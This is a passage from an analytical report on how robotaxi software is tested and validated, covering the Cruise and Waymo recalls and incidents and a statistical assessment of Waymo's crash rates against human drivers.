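The scenarios used to check the simulator must be "sufficient" to ensure that it performs the same way in other scenarios, which no manufacturer can prove. The near-miss test at GoMentum shows how hard this is to ensure, since the simulation matched one track run to within about 12 centimetres and another only to within 4 metres.

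According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN's NATM guidelines on test methods recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle rules, records a July 2024 proposal to turn these guidelines into formal provisions on virtual testing. The rules that followed in June 2026 require virtual tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reported. An amendment dated June 10, 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a duty to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the set of linked programs that produces the simulated result). This is useful because a regulator who knows that a toolchain has no validated model of rain can reject a wet-weather claim that depends on it.

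The summary of the amendment includes no numerical limit on error, and such a limit would not fit easily with the UN rules' approach. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

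Regulators have good reason not to set one limit on distance error for every simulator, because an error of 0.8 metres is harmless on a wide, empty road but decisive beside a double-parked van. They could instead limit the share of wrong verdicts. An authority could pick 300 simulated passes at random and have the manufacturer repeat them on a track. If the car passed every time, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its simulated passes were false. For the 15 GoMentum runs, that figure would have been 18% even if all of them had been safe. The manufacturer would have to repeat at least some of the tests after a major change to the car or the simulator.

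## Which failures on real streets did testing miss?

Developers' tests have missed some failures on public roads because nobody had tried the situation, or because the simulation misrepresented it, for example by making a bus driver too predictable. A car can also behave dangerously in a test and still pass if the pass criterion is wrong. Some failures occur only with hundreds of cars at once, so no test of a single car could produce them. Companies rarely publish what they tested before a release, so public records usually contain a better explanation of why a car went wrong than of why testing missed the failure.

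### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove through the junction of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco beside a car with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

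In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent traced the dragging to a tracking error. The software misjudged the pedestrian's position at the moment of impact and so classified the collision as a blow to the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after a serious collision but to pull over after a lesser one, so the car pulled over, dragging her. A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't identify them as part of a person.

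Every developer of a driverless car should expect that a person could end up lying under the car after a collision, even though the full sequence of events in this scenario is so unusual that it would fall below almost any threshold for foreseeability. A developer could test for this with a dummy and a stationary car, without working out how the person got there.

Scenario tests often end at the first contact. Waymo's comparison with the NIEON model, for example, counts collisions and estimates injuries from the impact, so it would not reveal a car that drove off afterwards. The pass criterion could also have been wrong, because pulling out of traffic is normally the right response to a minor bump. It is unclear from the public record whether Cruise had ever tested the pullover with a person under the car.

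More test miles would have been a poor way to find the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a crash, it estimated that without the change, a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have had between a 5% and a 39% chance of encountering at least one.

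A separate question is whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the first impact, on seeing someone in the crosswalk ahead. The approach speed in Santa Monica raises a similar question. Outsiders depended heavily on Cruise for the facts, and its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023.

### A repair for one cause of a wider problem

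When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers generally have to wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the path.

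The feature had caused no known harm of this kind before, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general, but combining them caused the fault. A test of the predictions alone could have missed it. So could a test of the whole car, if it ended once the car had stopped for the bus or if it counted only collisions as failures, since Waymo reported no collisions. The filing does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so it is unclear which of these explanations is right.

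Much of the road testing for an August release would have taken place during the school holidays, when few school buses run, which probably made errors around them harder to catch. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known incident on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going.

Police and school districts issued 12 citations related to the fault between September 25 and November 14. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week that October. That works out to roughly one citation for every 1.4 million miles after the wide release. At that rate, California's minimum of 50,000 test miles would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Violations were more common than citations. Claims Journal reports that by November 2026 the Austin school district had documented 19 violations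 and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin incident, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. A safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30, and the company installed it between November 5 and 17, "following successful validation", a phrase the recall filing does not explain. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and declined to suspend its service around schools.

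In a letter of November 20, Austin's school officials said that five of the 19 incidents had happened after Waymo told them about the software update, The Washington Times reports. Some of those five cars could still have been running the old software, because the installation took almost two weeks. In an NHTSA email of November 24, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had developed a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving while students were travelling.

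### The bus that a remote helper misjudged

A slow installation can't explain an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus on a four-lane street with a left-turn lane. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

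The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one after it.

So the car could stop as the repair intended and still break the law a moment later because a remote agent made a mistake. A simulation in which remote agents always answer correctly will pass the car in this scenario every time. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and its account does not explain why the agent got it wrong or whether the repaired software would have kept the car waiting if it had not requested help.

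The other five drivers show how much the choice of comparison matters. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often people illegally pass school buses. A car that illegally passed one bus in a thousand might compare well with those figures but poorly with a careful driver, who doesn't pass after seeing the stop arm.

### What "most incidents came after the fix" can prove

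On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, RQ26006, in which NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents". "A majority" of them happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The agency kept the totals confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

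The majority of incidents coming after the repair is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because the period since the repair is much longer than the period before it. Suppose NHTSA's count covers nine school weeks before the repair and 36 after it, with the same number of cars throughout. If the repair had done nothing, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If 60% did, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Without the confidential totals, outsiders can't distinguish a useless repair from one that removed most of the problem. In either case the repair was incomplete, since incidents continued.

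Waymo's cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 19 school weeks between March and the query. Waymo's reply that they received none is good evidence of a real improvement, provided that police and school districts kept issuing tickets as before. But the improvement may have come from changes made after the repair that Waymo had already validated. If citations stopped only in March, they continued for some months after that repair.

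### How to validate a repair

The simplest way to check a software fix is to replay the incidents that led to it. If the new software waits for the school bus in every replay, that is good evidence that the engineers removed the cause they found, but much weaker evidence that the car will wait for school buses in general.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet passes 100 school buses illegally. In 60 cases, the software calculated that the car was in the way. In 25 it missed the stop arm, and in 15 a remote helper gave the wrong answer. The engineers study a dozen incidents, then find and fix the first cause. Every replay of those 60 cases now passes, but the causes of the other 40 remain.

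To find the other 40%, the engineers would have to test the new software on a representative sample of all encounters with school buses, including those that went well before. If the repaired car still passes one bus in 500, they would need about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The tests should also include people's mistakes and delays, such as a remote helper who answers incorrectly one time in 100.

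Waymo began installing its update on cars six days after approving it. It was right to hurry, because a partial repair is better than none while children are crossing the road. But an urgent repair needs a second round of validation after release, and a company should probably not call the problem solved until that is finished. Alternatively, it could restrict the service in the meantime, as the Austin district wanted.

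### When the whole fleet needs help at once

A substation fire on December 20, 2025 cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's software was supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. A few days after a power cut, the company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage, but that they sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

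A simple calculation shows how such a precaution can suddenly stop working. Suppose 10 remote helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for an average of 20 minutes between requests:

| Cars in service | Requests per minute if nobody has to wait | Cars stopped, waiting for an answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
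| 300 | 15 | A few | Usually under a minute |
| 600 | 30 | About 200 | About 10 minutes |

When the fleet doubles to 600 cars, the queue grows until a third of them are stopped in the road. The 400 still driving produce 20 requests a minute, which is all the helpers can handle. Delays could be worse in a real city, because stopped cars block others, which may then ask for help themselves.

Testing a single car would not reveal this failure. The car would stop at the dark signal, send a query to a helper, get a quick answer and drive on, so it would pass. The failure depends on the size of the fleet, the number of helpers and the share of the city without power. A robotaxi company can test for it by simulating a power cut and calculating how many helpers it would need, as call centres routinely do for surges in calls. Waymo's statement did not make clear whether the company had run such a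 test and underestimated the demand, or had never run one at this scale.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then make fewer requests for human checks, which should shorten the queue, but some crossings would no longer be checked by a person. To validate the change, the company would have to show both that the queue stays short and that the cars can judge a crowded, unlit junction by themselves.

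### Closed lanes that kept catching cars

During a power cut, police officers may also stand in the middle of junctions to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 concern both that situation and temporary lane closures on freeways. Roadworks on city streets use similar cones and signs.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records an earlier recall, which Waymo decided on in June 2026 and which covered 3,871 vehicles. For the later events, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, draw on the recall documents from November:

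| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software from June 16 |
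| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Issued another update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Halted freeway driving nationwide the following week |

Waymo said that in the May incidents the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. Better detection of cones would fix only the first problem. The June update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. But the filing does not show whether Waymo had tested similar layouts of cones before May, or how it tested the update before freeway driving resumed on June 25.

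Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, because they ran the same software and in some cases probably met the same closure. For the same reason, a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure provide little more evidence that the repair worked than one car does. To validate the repair, Waymo would need to count how many separate closures its cars had handled correctly, across a range of signs, cone spacings and times of day.

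California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, noting that the latest entries into closed lanes came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but construction workers have little protection from a car that enters at speed.

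### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Press reports gave different counts of the vehicles affected. Rivers found 4,488 vehicles in the recall documents, covering the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays an early report of 3,871, the same figure as in the June filing.

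The recall on traffic direction followed a collision. A Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a bus passed between a human driver and the officer, the driver would normally assume that "stop" still applied. A car that responds only to what its sensors detect at that moment might act as if the instruction had ended.

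Engineers could easily test for this fault by having an actor signal the car to stop and then driving a van between them for three seconds. The car would pass if it stayed where it was. Repeating a test in which the actor stays in plain view would never reveal the fault. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether Waymo's tests included a hidden officer. The scenario may have been missing, or the simulation may have kept the officer visible when a real one would have been hidden.

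Waymo finished installing the update for hand signals on November 6, before it filed the recall. At the end of November, the closed-lane recall still had no finished remedy, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways nationwide. This kept them away from freeway roadworks but didn't address closures on city streets. Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo car drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix on November 20. This is a single local report, and it doesn't establish whether the car failed to detect the tape or detected it and drove on.

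### Sensible rules in the wrong place

Most of these failures involved a rule that is sensible in other situations. Pulling over after a minor bump clears the road, but Cruise's car did it with a person underneath. Making way for a bus is good driving unless the bus is stopped for children. Having a human confirm a decision is cautious, but it can block traffic across a city if every car needs confirmation at once. Avoiding a freeway hazard is usually right, but not if the car has to enter a lane where people are working.

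A company can test each rule thoroughly in the situations it was written for and never discover that two rules conflict. Testing rules in pairs would be more likely to expose such conflicts. A car with 40 important rules has 780 pairs, which is a manageable number to simulate, although each pair would still need many variations. Testing pairs would not catch every failure, because the hidden officer case is mainly a problem of memory and the failure during the power cut also depended on the size of the fleet.

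Crash counts would have done little to reveal most of these problems early. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes, and the main problem during the power cut was stationary cars. Much of the evidence came from bus cameras, police officers and the company's own monitoring. Stop-arm cameras on school buses record violations automatically, but a car that passes too close to a cyclist may leave no record outside the company. Whether a failure becomes public therefore depends partly on whether someone was well placed to notice it.

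Recalls show only the faults that testing missed. Suppose one developer's tests catch 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults before release, and another's catch 90 of 100. The public sees ten faults from each, although the second developer misses faults ten times as often. A regulator can't tell the two apart from recalls alone. It would also need to know how many faults each developer found before release, how serious they were and which tests found them.

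## What do the crash records of driverless fleets show?

A list of recalls can't show how often a fleet hurts people. A count of its crashes can, provided that the company also publishes how far its cars have driven. Waymo publishes both for its rider-only service. Its latest release, dated September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

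| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
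| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences. The ranges are a little too narrow because they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault. This helps explain the much weaker result for front-to-rear crashes, because careful driving does much more to keep a car from hitting others than from being hit. These crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected of human drivers.

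In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, separated rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, a figure based on only two crashes. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, based on 13 crashes, but the 95% range for that figure just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars often braked abruptly for no good reason, other drivers would probably hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars, and these data show no sign of that.

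### Building the human benchmark

The expected number of crashes for human drivers comes from state police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo includes only data on passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and it excludes freeways, so its results can't be used to judge how safely its cars drive on the freeways California has barred them from.

NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to police, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for these. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. Without the correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

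In its announcement of the figures, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each of the 841 prevented crashes would have hurt at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is itself an estimate and falls to about 513 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any that went unreported among human drivers would make its cars look worse by comparison than they are.

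Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to match where its cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi that crashed 3.5 times per million miles would look 25% worse than people against the 2.8 average, but 27% better against the adjusted 4.8.

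Waymo (2025) added this adjustment in January 2025 and, in the same release, began to count injuries of unknown severity in crash reports, which would tend to raise its total. The company still can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and that a far larger share of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Driving late at night is riskier, while slow streets make severe crashes less likely, so these differences probably distort the comparison in opposite directions.

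Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, because that is what a fleet's own record measures. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's record with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers' by about three-quarters.

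### Three serious crashes

Waymo's rates for each city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. With only three crashes, chance has a large effect on the total, and the standard way to allow for it is an exact Poisson interval. The upper limit is 8.8, the long-run average at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer crashes. The lower limit is 0.6, the average at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing both limits by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives a range of 1% to 15% of the human rate.

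Even allowing for worse luck in future, Waymo's cars appear to be involved in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these streets. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles. The figure rose to 94% in June and 95% in September, but these differences mean very little. All three figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, while the number expected of human drivers grew from about 37 to 58.

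Some serious crashes may also be missing. Waymo needs the police report to count a crash as serious, and it marks the case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. This affects recent crashes most. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall, but only to 90%, with a range of roughly 77% to 96%.

Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo's table gives a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a record of no serious crashes is strong evidence that the fleet is safer.

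### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, only about six vehicles would be expected in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That is more than the three or four deaths expected at the national rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two vehicles.

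Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones. Unless an "unknown" case was fatal, its cars have therefore been in no more than about three fatal crashes. Each possible count supports a different conclusion:

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo car | Share of the human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–62% |
| 1 | 17% | Under 1% to 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 4–121% |
| 3 | 50% | 10–147% |

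Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its fatal-crash rate is below the human rate only with no more than one fatal crash. Even with none, it could prove a reduction of only about 38%. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. But Waymo's cars drove only 50 million miles without a driver in that period, and human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

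The evidence on fatal crashes should improve fairly soon. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they will have driven about 480 million miles in total by mid-2027. Human drivers would be expected to have between 10 and 11 vehicles in fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo had four or fewer, its rate would be lower by a statistically significant margin.

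Until then, fewer deaths can only be inferred from fewer serious injuries. That inference is good in most respects. Waymo points out that its cars are designed to avoid speeding and are incapable of drunk or distracted driving, which are all leading causes of fatal crashes. But human crashes are a poor guide to how often a car will fail in ways that people don't, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A few such failures, each more likely to kill than an ordinary crash, could make the reduction in deaths much smaller than the reduction in injuries.

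### Who has checked the numbers?

Waymo's employees choose the method, do the analysis and publish the results, which invites suspicion. But the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires, and Waymo lists the cases so that others can repeat its calculations. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also went through peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles, sorted the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. The website uses the same method, although reviewers don't check each new release.

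The study was also designed to follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. These include reconciling differences in how the two groups report crashes, and using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which can mislead. For example, going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks like the same gain as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%. The checklist is sensible, and specialists are turning it into an international standard. But several of its authors work for Waymo, and Waymo assessed its own compliance.

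Teoh and Kidd are also among its authors, so IIHS has some connection to Waymo's methods. Their study is still the most useful outside check because it accounts for unreported crashes by lowering the robotaxi count instead of raising the human count. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo's cars with no driver aboard. Waymo's resulting crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

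The results for individual cities agree much less well:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's method | Waymo's reduction | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS's method | IIHS's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |

The periods differ, and the IIHS figure for Los Angeles comes from only two Waymo crashes. But the human rate in San Francisco is five times as high in one analysis as in the other, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. When IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco was only 35%. Waymo's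 choice probably gives a fairer comparison for a city-centre service, but the result for one city can depend heavily on which area analysts include.

The IIHS method has a weakness because it relies on descriptions written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to make similar judgements about reports from all operators. The model labelled 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting to the police because the written account didn't mention the injury, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. If such gaps had hidden one in ten of Waymo's reportable crashes from IIHS, the overall reduction would still be about 65%.

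Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on Waymo's own reporting, because the company can't decide who makes a claim against it. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims. People make these when they believe the other side should pay, so the claims leave out many crashes in which someone ran into a Waymo. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles and, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo staff co-wrote both studies.

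### Drunk drivers and old cars

Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. The company reasonably says that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. But a comparison with the average can't show that a car meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

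The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Together with the figures for all drivers, this implies that people in the newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the whole population. Newer equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

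No comparable study excludes bad drivers, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. If half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers involved someone drunk or careless, removing those would leave 29, almost ten times as many as Waymo had. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the same assumption would leave 84 or 85, and Waymo had 88. Waymo's record therefore suggests that it beats careful drivers on serious crashes overall, but it does not suggest the same for front-to-rear injury crashes.

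### Empty cars

A robotaxi often has nobody in it, so fewer people can be hurt when it crashes. This matters more as the share of miles driven without a rider rises. Hubbard reports that this share of Waymo's California miles rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third.

Jang estimated the effect of empty cars using 167 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 44% of the crashes involving occupied robotaxis and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars in the study. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash caused an injury. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion once every car carried a passenger, it would have had about 285 instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. This is only a rough guide, because occupied cars may drive at different times and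 on different streets from empty ones.

Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is the better answer, because having no one in the car can't lower that count.

The effect of robotaxis on crashes also depends on how much driving they add, including empty miles. At California's recent rate, a Waymo drives 1.92 miles for each mile with a rider aboard. If its crash rate there matched its overall record, an 82% reduction per mile driven would be a reduction of about 66% per mile of passenger travel, compared with a private car that makes no empty trips. A robotaxi would cause more injury crashes than it prevented only if it drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. But some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, so their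 trips may not replace any human-driven miles.

### Old software in the average

Waymo's totals combine all its software versions. The company says that dividing the miles more finely would leave too few crashes for useful statistics, and that researchers routinely group versions and even manufacturers when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. But much of that driving is recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026.

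Subtracting the June release's figures from the September release's gives a rough result for the spring of 2026 alone. Waymo's cars had about 30 injury crashes in that period, and human drivers would have had about 160 over the same miles. The reduction is again a little over 80%, so there is no sign that Waymo's recent results are worse than its earlier ones.

The crash record is much less sensitive to problems in a single new release. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles and has twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, which should worry the company after two or three weeks of driving. But the expected number of serious crashes would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2, so there would most likely be none.

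### Harm without a crash

Hawkins (2026) reported after the March release that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash rates leave out cars that pass stopped school buses, block junctions during a power cut or delay an ambulance, unless there is a collision. Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle runs into a robotaxi that has stopped in the road.

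Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if the robotaxi itself was hit. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and strikes a cyclist, the company leaves the crash out, even if it reported the crash to NHTSA. This is statistically sound because police records don't list vehicles that nobody touched, so the human benchmark leaves out such cases too. But stopping in odd places is a much more typical fault of robotaxis than of people. Waymo could publish these crashes as a separate count, without comparing them with human drivers.

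Other harms can increase while crash rates fall. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions of any size in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles. Complaints rose over the same period, according to Hubbard.

### Why the result is only Waymo's

Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 possibly police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Amazon's Zoox between 2021 and 2024, including crashes with a safety operator aboard. Zoox had about a ninth as many crashes as Waymo, but without its mileage, outsiders can't tell whether it crashed less often per mile. Missing mileage also prevents them from calculating a comparable rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Crash figures for the driver-assistance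 systems in cars Tesla sells to the public are not a substitute, because the person at the wheel may have prevented some crashes.

Jang tried to learn about the other operators without mileage data by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. These shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

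The federal reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies, so an analyst could mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's. Tow counts are also misleading. In 791 crashes only the robotaxi was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies send a truck for any car that can't drive itself away.

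An early comparison in San Francisco shows why one company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's first million or so driverless miles in the city with about three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers and Cruise's crashed significantly more often, although the same regulators had allowed both companies to carry passengers there. The distances were short, and the two fleets didn't drive at exactly the same times and places.

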